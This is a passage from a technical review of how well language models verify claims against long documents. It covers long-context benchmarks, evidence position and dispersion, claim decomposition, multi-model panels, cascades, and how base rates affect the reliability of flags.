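Pham and colleagues also trained small models for this task. They had larger models compress each of 479 public-domain books into chapter outlines about a tenth as long, then write pairs of claims from the outlines. Only 27% of claims written from the full text were free of faults such as a wrong label or a wrong chapter reference, compared with 83% of claims written from outlines. Training on 16,000 claims raised Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9% to 76.0% on similar synthetic pairs, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Outlines leave out small details, which human readers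 often wrote claims about, so a checker can learn to verify the main events of a book and still miss a detail in one paragraph.

### What made the novels hard

The task was hard partly because models had to combine evidence. Karpinska and colleagues had readers mark how much of the book was needed to judge 121 of the pairs. Nearly half required reasoning over the whole book, and 12% could be settled from one or two sentences. Pooled over the six commercial models, accuracy was 59.8% on pairs that needed a sentence or two, 47.6% on those that needed a longer passage and 41.6% on those that needed the whole book.

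The models scored 59.8% on the easiest group, still far below their scores on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which researchers insert an unrelated sentence into a long text and ask the model to find it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on the basic version of that test and 40.2% on the novels. An inserted sentence stands out from the surrounding text more than the relevant sentence in a novel does.

Irrelevant text also lowered scores on its own. For four collections of short stories, the researchers gave models the same claims with either the one relevant story or the full collection. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the full collection. The other Claude and GPT models dropped less, and the Gemini models were fairly steady.

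But length doesn't fully explain how well the models did. They did better on historical novels (56.4%) than on contemporary ones (46.8%), although the historical novels were longer on average. They did worst on fantasy and science fiction (38.8%), where the reader has to learn from the book how an invented world works. Background knowledge presumably helps with historical settings and is less useful, or even misleading, in invented ones.

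A model can wrongly accept a claim about a whole text when it finds supporting evidence but misses an exception. Claude 3 Opus, for example, accepted the claim that none of the writers on a train went on a certain excursion because they had to stay for a festival event. It found a passage about chairs set out for the festival and had good evidence about most of the writers, but it missed that Juliet, who is also a writer, went on the excursion.

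### Searching the book first

Karpinska and colleagues also compared giving a model the whole book with giving it retrieved excerpts. BM25, a search program that ranks text by the words it shares with a query, chose excerpts of about 285 words each. GPT-4o then judged the claims from those excerpts alone.

| Text given to GPT-4o | True claims accepted (%) | False claims rejected (%) | Pairs right (%) |
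|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 33.7 | 90.0 | 28.2 |
| 25 excerpts | 57.5 | 81.7 | 44.1 |
| 50 excerpts | 65.7 | 79.6 | 49.7 |
| Whole book | 77.5 | 75.9 | 55.8 |

The last row covers only books that fit in GPT-4o's context window. The gap was similar on pairs that all the commercial models could attempt, with 58.2% for the whole book and 51.0% for 50 excerpts.

Given five excerpts from a novel, GPT-4o rejected two-thirds of the true claims. Many of those rejections may have been correct judgements of what it had read, because a few pages often don't support a claim that the whole novel does. In those cases, the retrieval step had left out the evidence. Someone who sees only the final verdict can't tell this kind of failure from a misreading, although the two need different fixes.

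Retrieval kept most of the accuracy with 50 excerpts, which made up about 17% of a book on average. It worked best on pairs that could be judged from a sentence or two. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 73.3% of those pairs right, though there were only about 15 of them, compared with 41.4% of the pairs that needed the whole book. The excerpts were also ordered by relevance rather than by their place in the story, which makes it harder to follow how events develop.

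These results favour reading the whole document when it fits in the context window, at least for claims about a plot. Retrieval should be at less of a disadvantage for a manual or a contract, where one clause often settles a question. Neither comparison includes a current model, and newer models may be better at reading whole books and at deciding what to look up.

### Question answering as a substitute

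Most newer tests of models on long documents use questions instead of claims. In a question-answering test, a model might have to say which of two films came out first, while in a claim-checking test it would have to judge whether the document supports the claim "*Musa* came out before *Bichunmoo*." Both tasks require finding and combining evidence, so a model that can't find a fact when answering a question will probably miss it when checking a claim.

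Results on question answering apply only partly to claim checking. A benchmark question usually has an answer somewhere in the text, so a model can stop searching when it finds one, whereas a claim may have no support anywhere. Even when a checker finds support, it may still have to look for an exception. Question answering is therefore a weak test of whether a model can recognise that a document doesn't address a claim.

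A claim also supplies names and details to search for, which a question may not. This helps when the claim is true, but when it is false, the details can lead the checker to a passage that almost matches. One of the small models that Pham and colleagues trained wrongly accepted 97 false claims about books but wrongly rejected only 37 true ones. The false claims it accepted most often changed an event or a person, for instance by saying that the wrong man had a stolen herd of cattle.

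Question-answering results are thus reasonable evidence about which documents are hard to use, but weak evidence about how often a checker makes mistakes, or how many of those mistakes are accepting unsupported claims rather than rejecting supported ones.

### Scope, dispersion and depth

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker et al., 2026) gives exact definitions of three things besides length that can make a long document hard to use. The definitions concern questions, but they apply equally well to most claims.

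*Evidence scope* is the share of the document that the evidence takes up. If the document has L tokens and the evidence passages have S tokens in total, then

scope = S / L.

*Evidence dispersion* measures how far apart the evidence passages are. Let H be the distance from the start of the first passage to the end of the last, in tokens. Then

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S).

Dispersion is the fraction of a document's irrelevant text that lies between the first and last passages of evidence. It is 0 when the evidence is a single block, and 1 when the evidence includes both the first and last words of the document but doesn't fill it.

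*Reasoning depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before, counting the initial lookup. To decide which of two films came out first, a model looks up two dates and compares them. The lookups don't depend on each other, so the depth is 2. The claim that the invented museum's request needs a budget signed by a chartered accountant has a depth of 4, because it takes one lookup and then three inferences, each of which depends on the step before.

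Suppose the evidence in a 100,000-token document consists of two 300-token passages, one starting at token 10,000 and the other at token 90,000.

1. The evidence has 600 tokens, so the scope is 600 / 100,000 = 0.6%.
2. The second passage ends 300 tokens after it starts, so H = 80,000 + 300 = 80,300.
3. The irrelevant text between the passages is 80,300 − 600 = 79,700 tokens, out of 99,400 irrelevant tokens in the document.
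4. The dispersion is 79,700 / 99,400, or about 0.80.

If the second passage started at token 10,500 instead, the scope would still be 0.6%, but the dispersion would fall to 0.002. A 1,000-token chunk could then contain both passages, whereas no chunk of ordinary size could in the original case.

The dispersion formula uses only the two ends of the evidence, so ten passages spread evenly through a document can have the same dispersion as nine together at the start and one at the end, though the second arrangement seems easier to use. Dispersion is also undefined for a claim such as "the handbook does not mention sabbaticals". The evidence for that claim is the whole text, so S equals L and the formula divides zero by zero.

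### How much each property matters

Qin and colleagues assembled 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The median scope was 0.66%, close to the figure in the worked example. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models, then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each property with the others held fixed.

Longer documents lowered scores more when the evidence was dispersed. For questions with fairly concentrated evidence, the predicted score was 1.13 points lower at the 75th percentile of document length for that type of question than at the 25th. For questions with fairly dispersed evidence, it was 2.01 points lower. The difference of 0.88 points has a 95% interval of 0.32 to 1.45.

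The abstract says performance on dispersed evidence falls "sharply" with length, which is a strong word for a two-point drop. The comparison leaves out the shortest quarter and the longest quarter of the documents for each type of question, so the drop may be larger at extreme lengths. But within the usual range, these models' performance held up rather well on longer documents.

The other properties had effects of similar size. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the score by 2.14 points for scope, 1.60 for depth and 1.10 for dispersion, compared with 1.66 for length. The effects add up, and questions in the lowest third for both scope and dispersion scored 6.5 points higher than those in the highest third for both.

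Some of these estimates are less reliable than others. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better as scope increased, unlike the other three models. Two models independently assessed the reasoning depth of every question and agreed on only 65.6% of them. Questions with both dispersed evidence and deep reasoning had the lowest scores, but 62% of them came from one source, and removing that source eliminated most of the effect of depth among questions with dispersed evidence. The study compares different questions, so it can't show that dispersion causes the errors. Moving the evidence around within the same document would be a better test.

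### Evidence in the middle

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, ran that kind of test on fact-checking, although they moved the evidence as a single block rather than scattering it. They took claims from three datasets, each claim labelled as supported or refuted by a set of evidence sentences. They inserted the block of evidence into unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas and tested 11 positions for it, from start to end. The total length was about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens.

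The table shows accuracy on FEVEROUS, the dataset where evidence helped most. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the four lengths.

| Model | Claim only (%) | Evidence without filler (%) | Evidence at the start (%) | Evidence in the middle (%) | Evidence at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 82 | 69–75 | 52–63 | 67–76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 82 | 83–84 | 71–83 | 79–82 |
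| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 82 | 80–84 | 76–83 | 70–81 |

Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was near the start or end of the text and lower when it was in between. Nelson Liu and colleagues had described the same pattern in question answering and called it "lost in the middle". The effect was severe for Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 52% when the evidence was in the middle of 16,000 tokens. That was barely better than guessing and ten points below its score with no evidence at all. The filler text had kept the model from using either the evidence or what it had learned in training.

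The larger models held up better, and greater length didn't always lower their accuracy. Qwen3 32B was least accurate at 4,000 tokens for all three evidence positions in the table, and it was most accurate at 16,000 when the evidence was in the middle. Bernardelle and colleagues found that average accuracy tended to fall with length, but this exception makes it hard to predict how well a given model will do at a given length.

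The experiment isolates the effect of position, but it differs from ordinary fact-checking in two ways. An article about llamas contains nothing that could be mistaken for evidence about most claims, whereas a real report has many sentences that could be. And every claim was either supported or refuted, so the test can't show whether long texts make models judge claims supported when the text doesn't address them.

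Decision models have the same weakness. Duan and colleagues tested one, Jev, on questions about long texts. On LongBench, its accuracy was 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but fell to 74.5% for texts of around 20,000 tokens. The longer texts came with different questions, so harder questions may explain some of the drop.

Another of their tests, BABILong, gives cleaner evidence about position. The researchers grouped the results by where in the text the one sentence answering each question appeared. All three models did worst when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%. A model restricted to a few permitted answers still has to read the same input.

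This result is for question answering, but the fact-checking results above show the same pattern, so it probably affects Jev's claim checking too, though the size of the loss is less certain. A developer can reduce the risk by placing the most relevant passages first or last, but only if the search program ranks them well and the checker doesn't have to read a document in its original order.

### Finding one match or ruling out all others

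A checker can confirm that a report mentions side effects by finding one sentence that does, but has to examine every sentence to confirm that the report never mentions them. Jain and Velingker (2026) tested a similar contrast in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, using lists of about 128,000 tokens of random words.

In one task, models had to search a list for five consecutive words that met certain spelling conditions. The researchers asked for either one such sequence or all of them. Each list contained exactly one, so the right answer was the same, but a model asked for all had to rule out others. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 93% when asked for one sequence to 59% when asked for all, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed (95% and 93%). Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to improve, but only because it had refused to answer some of the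 easier questions.

In a harder task, models had to find consecutive words in alphabetical order. The table gives accuracy with high reasoning effort.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sorted run of five words | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find a sorted run among eight scattered near-copies | 1 | 0 | 2 |
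| Find a sorted run next to eight near-copies | 98 | 70 | 64 |

A near-copy is a run of five words that would be in order if two neighbouring words inside it swapped places. The models nearly always failed when eight near-copies were scattered through the list, but eight placed next to the correct run did not hurt their performance. The models could evidently tell a near-copy from the correct run once they had located the right part of the list.

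Near-copies also occur in claim checking. A long clinical report may contain a dozen sentences about falls that differ only in the dose, the group or the period, with just one matching the claim. A checker can compare these sentences if they are in one table, but it may accept the first one that seems to match if they are spread over 80 pages.

These scores are a poor guide to how well models check claims against real documents. When Jain and Velingker used the words of real documents instead of random strings, Opus 4.6 scored 61% without near-copies, 49% with scattered ones and 93% with clustered ones, so scattering lowered the score much less than it had with random strings. Many failures also came from limiting each model's output to 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score on the basic task with random words from 62% to 92%. Checking alphabetical order is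 also a different skill from understanding sentences. The tests make it plausible that claims such as "the report never mentions side effects" are harder to check than claims about a single passage, and that thinking helps with them, but they don't show how often current checkers get such claims wrong.

Claims about a whole document may be a particular problem for a decision model, because it can't search the text step by step and keep notes. Splitting the document and asking about each chunk should help, because questions like "does this page mention side effects?" are easy. The developer has to recognise that the claim is about the whole document and combine the answers accordingly.

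### Document length on LLM-AggreFact

Hobbs and Hinson broke down their results on the main claim-checking benchmark by source document length. Readers A and B are two commercial decision models, and GauntletScore combines them with a general model.

| Source length (words) | Claims | GauntletScore (%) | Reader A alone (%) | Reader B alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 8,524 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
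| 200 to 399 | 11,185 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| 400 to 799 | 6,056 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| 800 and over | 3,555 | 77.4 | 74.7 | 74.3 |

Both decision models scored about six points lower in balanced accuracy on the longest documents than on the shortest. Length may not be the only cause, because each row has a somewhat different mix of the benchmark's 11 datasets, and some datasets are harder or have worse labels. Accuracy also rises slightly in the last row, which suggests that something besides length affects it.

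The comparison within each row is more reliable, since all three systems judged the same claims. GauntletScore's lead over the decision models grew from under one point on the shortest documents to about three on the longest. Some of the gain came from splitting the claim rather than the document. On the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore got 15 claims right that Reader A got wrong. Eight of them depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time, which exposed a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary. AI agents produced these counts by reading the errors, and no person checked the counts.

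The table also shows that the benchmark's documents are short. Two-thirds of the claims have a source of under 400 words, and only 12% have one of 800 words or more. The average novel in NoCha has nearly 100,000 words. A checker's score on LLM-AggreFact is therefore almost no evidence of how it would handle a 60-page handbook. A developer who needs to check claims against one would have to test the checker on documents of that length, including some where an exception appears far from the rule it modifies.

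## Ways to make the judgement more reliable

Training a checker on examples with evidence removed can correct some of its errors, and a theorem prover can do the logical reasoning when sentences are easy to translate into formal logic. A developer can also keep the same models and write a better prompt, let the model reason before it answers, split the claim into parts, or combine several models. Several of these methods make a checker stricter, so it catches more unsupported claims but wrongly rejects more supported ones.

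### Instructions and worked examples

Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, three for each verdict. Each example contains a passage, a claim, the reasoning and the right verdict. They took the claims from ANLI and their own multi-step data, and edited reasoning that large models had written. On ClearFacts, their cleaned benchmark, adding the examples raised the scores of 11 of the 12 general models they tested. The table gives macro F1 for five of these models. The last column shows the range when the researchers swapped in four other sets of examples.

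| Model | No examples | Nine examples | Four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 86.4–87.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 | 85.3–85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.2 | 83.9 | 83.5–84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 | 73.4–75.1 |

The choice of examples made little difference. But the examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the instructions changed too. The prompt without examples told models to accept a claim that the passage strongly implies, while the prompt with examples told them to reject a claim if any of its information is missing from the passage. Seo and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately.

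The stricter wording probably had some effect, since models with the longer prompt accepted far fewer of the ambiguous claims in GrayFacts. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for the four main kinds of ambiguity fell from 83–91% to 56–67%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have been the only model that didn't improve. It was already strict, accepting only 51–69% of those claims with the shorter prompt, and the longer prompt lowered its score by about two points on the LLM-AggreFact datasets and about eight on SciFact. When a strict checker is made stricter, it presumably rejects more additional supported claims than unsupported ones.

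Examples also help less when they don't resemble the material being judged. With examples in the prompt, o1 and o3-mini each lost about 3.5 points on CoverBench. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's variety of tables and other formats, though a change that small on 238 claims could be chance. Including the examples also adds nine passages to every request, which raises the cost.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may need less help with the task itself. Developers still need to specify whether they count rounding as an error, and a few examples are an easy way to do that.

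A checker that can label a claim supported, refuted or undetermined also needs to be told not to treat a source's silence as refutation, because even Wikipedia leaves out many true facts. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then had GPT-4.1-nano compare claims from the articles with Wikipedia and other sources. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undetermined. If silence had counted as refutation, GPT-5-mini would have appeared to be wrong about nearly a third of its claims instead of 1.2%.

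The small judge still confused the two fairly often. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and thought that only 24 of the 99 claims were refuted, so at least nine of the judge's 33 refutations were wrong.

### Thinking before answering

Duan and colleagues found that thinking raised the accuracy of models with downloadable weights by six to nine points on the JEVal benchmark. That is an average over 36 datasets, most of which don't involve checking claims. The table shows results for three that do, and for GPQA, a set of expert science questions. Each of these four datasets has about 200 questions, and each cell gives accuracy without thinking, then with it.

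| Questions | Qwen3.5-4B (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of JEVal | 61.4 → 70.7 | 73.8 → 79.5 | 72.8 → 79.7 |
| GPQA | 31.3 → 60.1 | 46.5 → 80.3 | 44.9 → 73.2 |
| HaluEval: which of two summaries is faithful? | 66.0 → 73.0 | 79.0 → 84.5 | 78.5 → 85.0 |
| SciFact: does the abstract support the claim? | 78.5 → 82.0 | 85.0 → 86.5 | 85.0 → 88.5 |
| FEVER: does the evidence support the claim? | 81.5 → 75.5 | 95.5 → 85.5 | 93.0 → 91.0 |

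Thinking helped a lot with exam questions, moderately with comparing summaries and slightly with scientific claims, but all three models did worse with it on FEVER. DeepSeek got only four more claims wrong, which could be chance, but Qwen3.8-27B got 20 more wrong, which is too many to dismiss as chance.

Duan and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps a model given time to reason finds small gaps between evidence and claim that FEVER's annotators ignored. The accuracy figures can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the extra mistakes were rejections.

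Other evidence points to small gains from reasoning. Seo and colleagues found that versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's R1 model scored 3.6 and 1.7 points higher on ClearFacts than the ordinary versions. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, increasing the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model, raised its balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points and its cost by 20%. But this barely tested the effect of reasoning, because the model was prompted not to write out any reasoning and, even at high effort, typically used about 21 tokens of hidden reasoning per claim.

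Thinking also makes the model slower. In Duan and colleagues' benchmark runs, Qwen3.8-27B took an average of 73 seconds per FEVER claim with thinking and under four seconds without it. The delay is easiest to justify for claims that need several steps of inference or conflict with common belief, because earlier experiments found clear benefits there. For short claims whose evidence is stated explicitly, a developer should first check whether thinking helps.

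### Splitting a claim into parts

A long claim can hide one wrong detail among several correct ones. Splitting it makes the checker look at each detail. According to Saeed and Razniewski, the standard procedure goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. A model splits the text into short claims that each state one fact.
2. A search program finds evidence. FActScore used Wikipedia, and a successor called SAFE used Google Search.
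3. A checker judges each short claim separately.

A later version, VeriScore, leaves out opinions and other unverifiable statements and allows three verdicts instead of two. A system judging a single sentence normally accepts it only if every part is supported.

Here is an invented passage:

> The Riverside clinic hired two nurses in January 2015. By December, waiting times for referred patients had fallen from six weeks to four. Other patients waited as long as before.

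The claim is "Waiting times for referred patients at the Riverside clinic fell in 2015 because it had hired two nurses." A careful split produces three parts:

| Part | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Riverside clinic hired two nurses. | Supported |
| Waiting times for referred patients at the Riverside clinic fell in 2015. | Supported |
| The new nurses caused the fall in waiting times. | Not addressed |

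The third part has no support, so the whole claim is unsupported.

A careless split might produce only "It had hired two nurses" and "Waiting times fell in 2015". This omits "because", and the causal link was the only unsupported part of the claim. A lenient checker would accept both parts and therefore the whole claim. The second part also no longer says that it is only about referred patients, so a strict checker might reject it because other patients waited as long as before. That checker would then reject even a version of the claim that said nothing about causes.

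Developers try to prevent this with rules for splitting claims. Saeed and Razniewski require each part to name its subject, state one thing about it and keep any necessary modifiers. They also tell the model to avoid hedged claims, which is risky for fact-checking. The model could omit "The drug may reduce falls", leaving it unchecked, or remove the "may".

Even whole sentences are often unclear outside the text they came from. Seo and colleagues used a deliberately strict filter to remove vague claims, and it rejected 85 of 100 from RAGTruth and 71 of 100 from each TofuEval dataset. A developer can avoid much of the problem by giving the checker the full original text alongside each part.

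Hobbs and Hinson's commercial system, GauntletScore, splits claims into parts and combines several models. The table compares it with one of those models, Reader A, used alone on whole claims. The counts are calculated from the percentages Hobbs and Hinson report.

| | News summaries, Reader A | News summaries, GauntletScore | Wikipedia citations, Reader A | Wikipedia citations, GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
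| Supported claims kept | 488 of 501 | 476 of 501 | 98 of 111 | 79 of 111 |
| Unsupported claims caught | 21 of 57 | 33 of 57 | 206 of 247 | 229 of 247 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.1% | 76.5% | 85.8% | 81.9% |

On the news summaries (AggreFact-CNN), GauntletScore caught 12 more unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 12 more supported ones, so the two systems got the same number of claims right. Balanced accuracy still rose by nine points because this dataset has few unsupported claims and each one has a large effect on the score.

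The Wikipedia citations (WiCE) have few supported claims, so the effect was the opposite. GauntletScore caught 23 more unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 19 more supported ones, and its balanced accuracy fell by four points. The system became stricter on both datasets, and whether this looks like progress depends largely on the mix of supported and unsupported claims.

Many of the WiCE claims that GauntletScore failed to approve were fair. AI agents reviewed 30 of its errors on WiCE and found that it mostly rejected reasonable paraphrases or withheld approval over trivial missing details. In 9 of the 16 wrong rejections reviewed, both of its decision models had judged correctly when given the whole claim. The errors it caught in the news summaries were more serious, such as swapping two sides or giving the wrong time or quantity.

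Splitting a claim into parts can make a system stricter, because every part must pass for the claim to pass. A checker that accepts 95% of supported parts might accept only 81% of supported claims with four parts. Each extra part also adds the cost of another question.

### Requiring two models to agree

GauntletScore reaches its verdict as follows:

1. Two decision models from different companies, Readers A and B, answer fixed-choice questions about the claim.
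2. If both find the claim supported with high confidence, the system doesn't consult anyone else. Otherwise it also asks Reader C, a general frontier model.
3. A formula starts at even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies the odds by a number for each answer. That number, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the answer would be if the claim were supported than if it weren't. The formula limits the effect of any one answer and counts evidence from the same origin once.
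4. A contradiction counts only if two readers report it. A weighted vote settles other disagreements.
5. The system accepts the claim only if it reaches the highest verdict level, "Confirmed".

The company keeps its ratios secret, so this example of the formula uses invented ones. If two readers each give an answer with a ratio of 4, starting from even odds, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both answers rest on the same evidence and are therefore counted as one, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

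Hobbs and Hinson want two readers for each contradiction because false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. The table shows the result on their sample of 2,992 claims.

| System | Supported claims kept (%) | Unsupported claims caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Reader B alone | 89.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| Reader C alone | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
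| GauntletScore | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |

GauntletScore keeps more supported claims than Reader C, the strictest of the three, and catches fewer unsupported ones, which is the intended effect of the rule. It is still much stricter than Readers A and B, because a claim can fail when the system can't confirm it, even if nothing contradicts it.

The system's lead over Reader C is 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.4, so the two are statistically tied. The extra models changed the balance of errors and provided a record of how the system reached each verdict, but they did not clearly improve accuracy. They also saved little money, because the system had to consult Reader C on about four claims in five.

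Not every added safeguard clearly helped. One rule, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, caught 29 unsupported claims on the full test but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. The net effect is unclear because unsupported claims are rarer, so each one counts for more in balanced accuracy.

### Cascades and larger panels

A cascade uses a cheap model for most claims and an expensive one for the rest. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* describes one that accepts Jev's verdict when Jev's probability is confident and otherwise asks GPT-6 Astra. The results are for 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact:

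| System | Balanced accuracy (%) | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted (%) | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3 | 23.2 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8 | 14.1 | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.1 | 19.2 | $2.92 |

The cascade costs a third as much as GPT-6 Astra and is about as accurate, but it accepts more unsupported claims. It costs 61 times as much as Jev alone for a gain of 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error.

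A cascade is meant to send the claims that a cheap model is likely to get wrong to a more expensive one. Using Jev's probability to choose which claims to send to GPT-6 Astra worked no better than sending the same share at random. The probability was better at separating supported claims from unsupported ones than at separating Jev's correct verdicts from its mistakes, and only the latter helps in choosing which claims to send.

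A cascade can also look better than it is if researchers choose its confidence threshold on the same claims they use to score it. The cascade reached 75.8% this way, but scored 1.7 points lower when the researchers chose the threshold on separate claims.

Agreement between two models may be a better signal than one model's confidence. When Readers A and B both confidently found a claim supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. But that rate is high partly because more than half of the benchmark's claims are from RAGTruth, where 92% are supported.

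A larger panel can combine its models' outputs using learned weights instead of fixed rules. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a system by Onofri and Di Pietro from September 2026 that combines ten models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. It uses logistic regression, which weights each model's output, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. RAIM also uses the outputs to predict whether the panel will beat its best member. On eight benchmarks, it scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model at roughly 1/64 of the price, so a panel of small models is a way to save money but not to outperform the best single checker.

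### Why shared errors limit a panel

Suppose three checkers are each right about 80% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right whenever at least two of them are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%.

If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 80% of the time. Real checkers share some mistakes but not others. Suppose all three are wrong about the same 10% of claims and their other mistakes are independent. The vote is then right about 87% of the time, and adding more checkers that share those mistakes can't raise it above 90%.

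Jev and GPT-6 Astra make many of the same mistakes. The rates in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* imply that Jev misjudged 100 of the 495 claims and GPT-6 Astra misjudged 107, with 66 in common. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only about 22. Even choosing the right model every time the two disagreed would correct only 34 of Jev's 100 mistakes. Some of the 66 shared mistakes are probably claims with wrong labels, which both models judged correctly, so combining models couldn't improve the score on them.

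*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern on a related task, scoring texts against written criteria. On all seven sets of ratings, the models agreed with each other more than with the human labels. A panel of four models beat its best member by at most 2.3 points.

Models from different companies may share fewer errors. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared panels of three models for judging the behaviour of AI agents. The two most accurate panels used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while panels with two models from the same company ranked lower. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison used just 243 cases and the models within each panel also differed in ability.

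Disagreements between models can be more useful than their average score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs of models to score answers for training and found that averaging the two scores did no better than using the best single model. With one pair, dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which the models disagreed most raised the result to 0.8 points above that of the best single model. A fact-checking team could similarly send claims the models disagree on to a person, but it would still miss claims that every model gets wrong in the same way.

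## What a checker's error rate means in use

The chance that a checker's verdict is right depends on the base rate, meaning the share of claims that are actually unsupported. The same checker's "unsupported" verdicts can therefore be mostly right on one set of claims and mostly wrong on another.

### How many flags are correct

RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones, a base rate of 7.8%. On these claims, the GauntletScore system that Hobbs and Hinson built kept 84.9% of the supported claims and caught 90.8% of the unsupported ones. The number of correct and false flags follows from those figures:

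1. The system correctly flags 90.8% of the 1,269 unsupported claims, which is about 1,152.
2. It wrongly flags the remaining 15.1% of the 15,102 supported claims, which is about 2,280.
3. It therefore raises about 3,430 flags, and only a third of them are correct.

The table repeats the calculation for the same number of claims with a base rate of 40%.

| | 7.8% unsupported (RAGTruth) | 40% unsupported |
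|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 1,152 | 5,946 |
| Supported claims flagged | 2,280 | 1,483 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 34% | 80% |
| Supported claims passed | 12,822 | 8,340 |
| Unsupported claims passed | 117 | 602 |
| Share of passed claims that are unsupported | 0.9% | 6.7% |

If u is the base rate, c the share of unsupported claims caught and k the share of supported claims kept, the share of flags that are correct is

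uc / (uc + (1 − u)(1 − k)).

When unsupported claims are rare, a pass is very reliable and a flag is only a reason to check the claim again. When 40% of claims are unsupported, most flags are correct, but one passed claim in 15 is unsupported. The second column assumes that the system's two error rates stay the same, but they may change with a different kind of text.

A checker can save work even when most of its flags are false. The people who audited benchmark labels for Seo and colleagues took about four minutes per claim. At that speed, reviewing only the flagged RAGTruth claims would take about 230 hours instead of the 1,090 needed to review every claim, but it would miss 117 unsupported claims.

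### The same score with different errors

Reader B, one of the decision models inside GauntletScore, has almost the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth as the whole system.

| | GauntletScore | Reader B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims kept | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| Unsupported claims caught | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| False flags | 2,280 | 1,133 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 117 | 212 |

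GauntletScore catches 95 more unsupported claims but raises about 1,150 more false flags, or about 12 for each extra unsupported claim it catches. It is the better choice only if missing an unsupported claim does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false flag.

Balanced accuracy hides this because it weights the two rates equally, while RAGTruth has 12 supported claims for every unsupported one. The same thing happens on other datasets. On ExpertQA, Reader A kept 70.1% of supported claims and caught 51.3% of unsupported ones, while GauntletScore kept 60.5% and caught 59.5%, yet their balanced accuracies were within a point of each other.

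### Which error costs more

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* argues that missing an unsupported claim is usually worse than rejecting a supported one. A rejection leads to a retry, a second opinion or a cautious note to the user, whereas a miss means publishing a mistake that appears to have been checked. But on RAGTruth, GauntletScore wrongly flagged nearly 20 supported claims for each unsupported one it missed, and a reviewer who learns to ignore flags will also miss the correct ones.

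In a newsroom, the reporter usually has the source at hand and can check a flagged claim in a few minutes. A small error in a routine story may need only a correction, so a lenient checker that people use may be best. An unsupported accusation against a named person can do lasting harm and lead to a lawsuit, so those claims justify a stricter checker.

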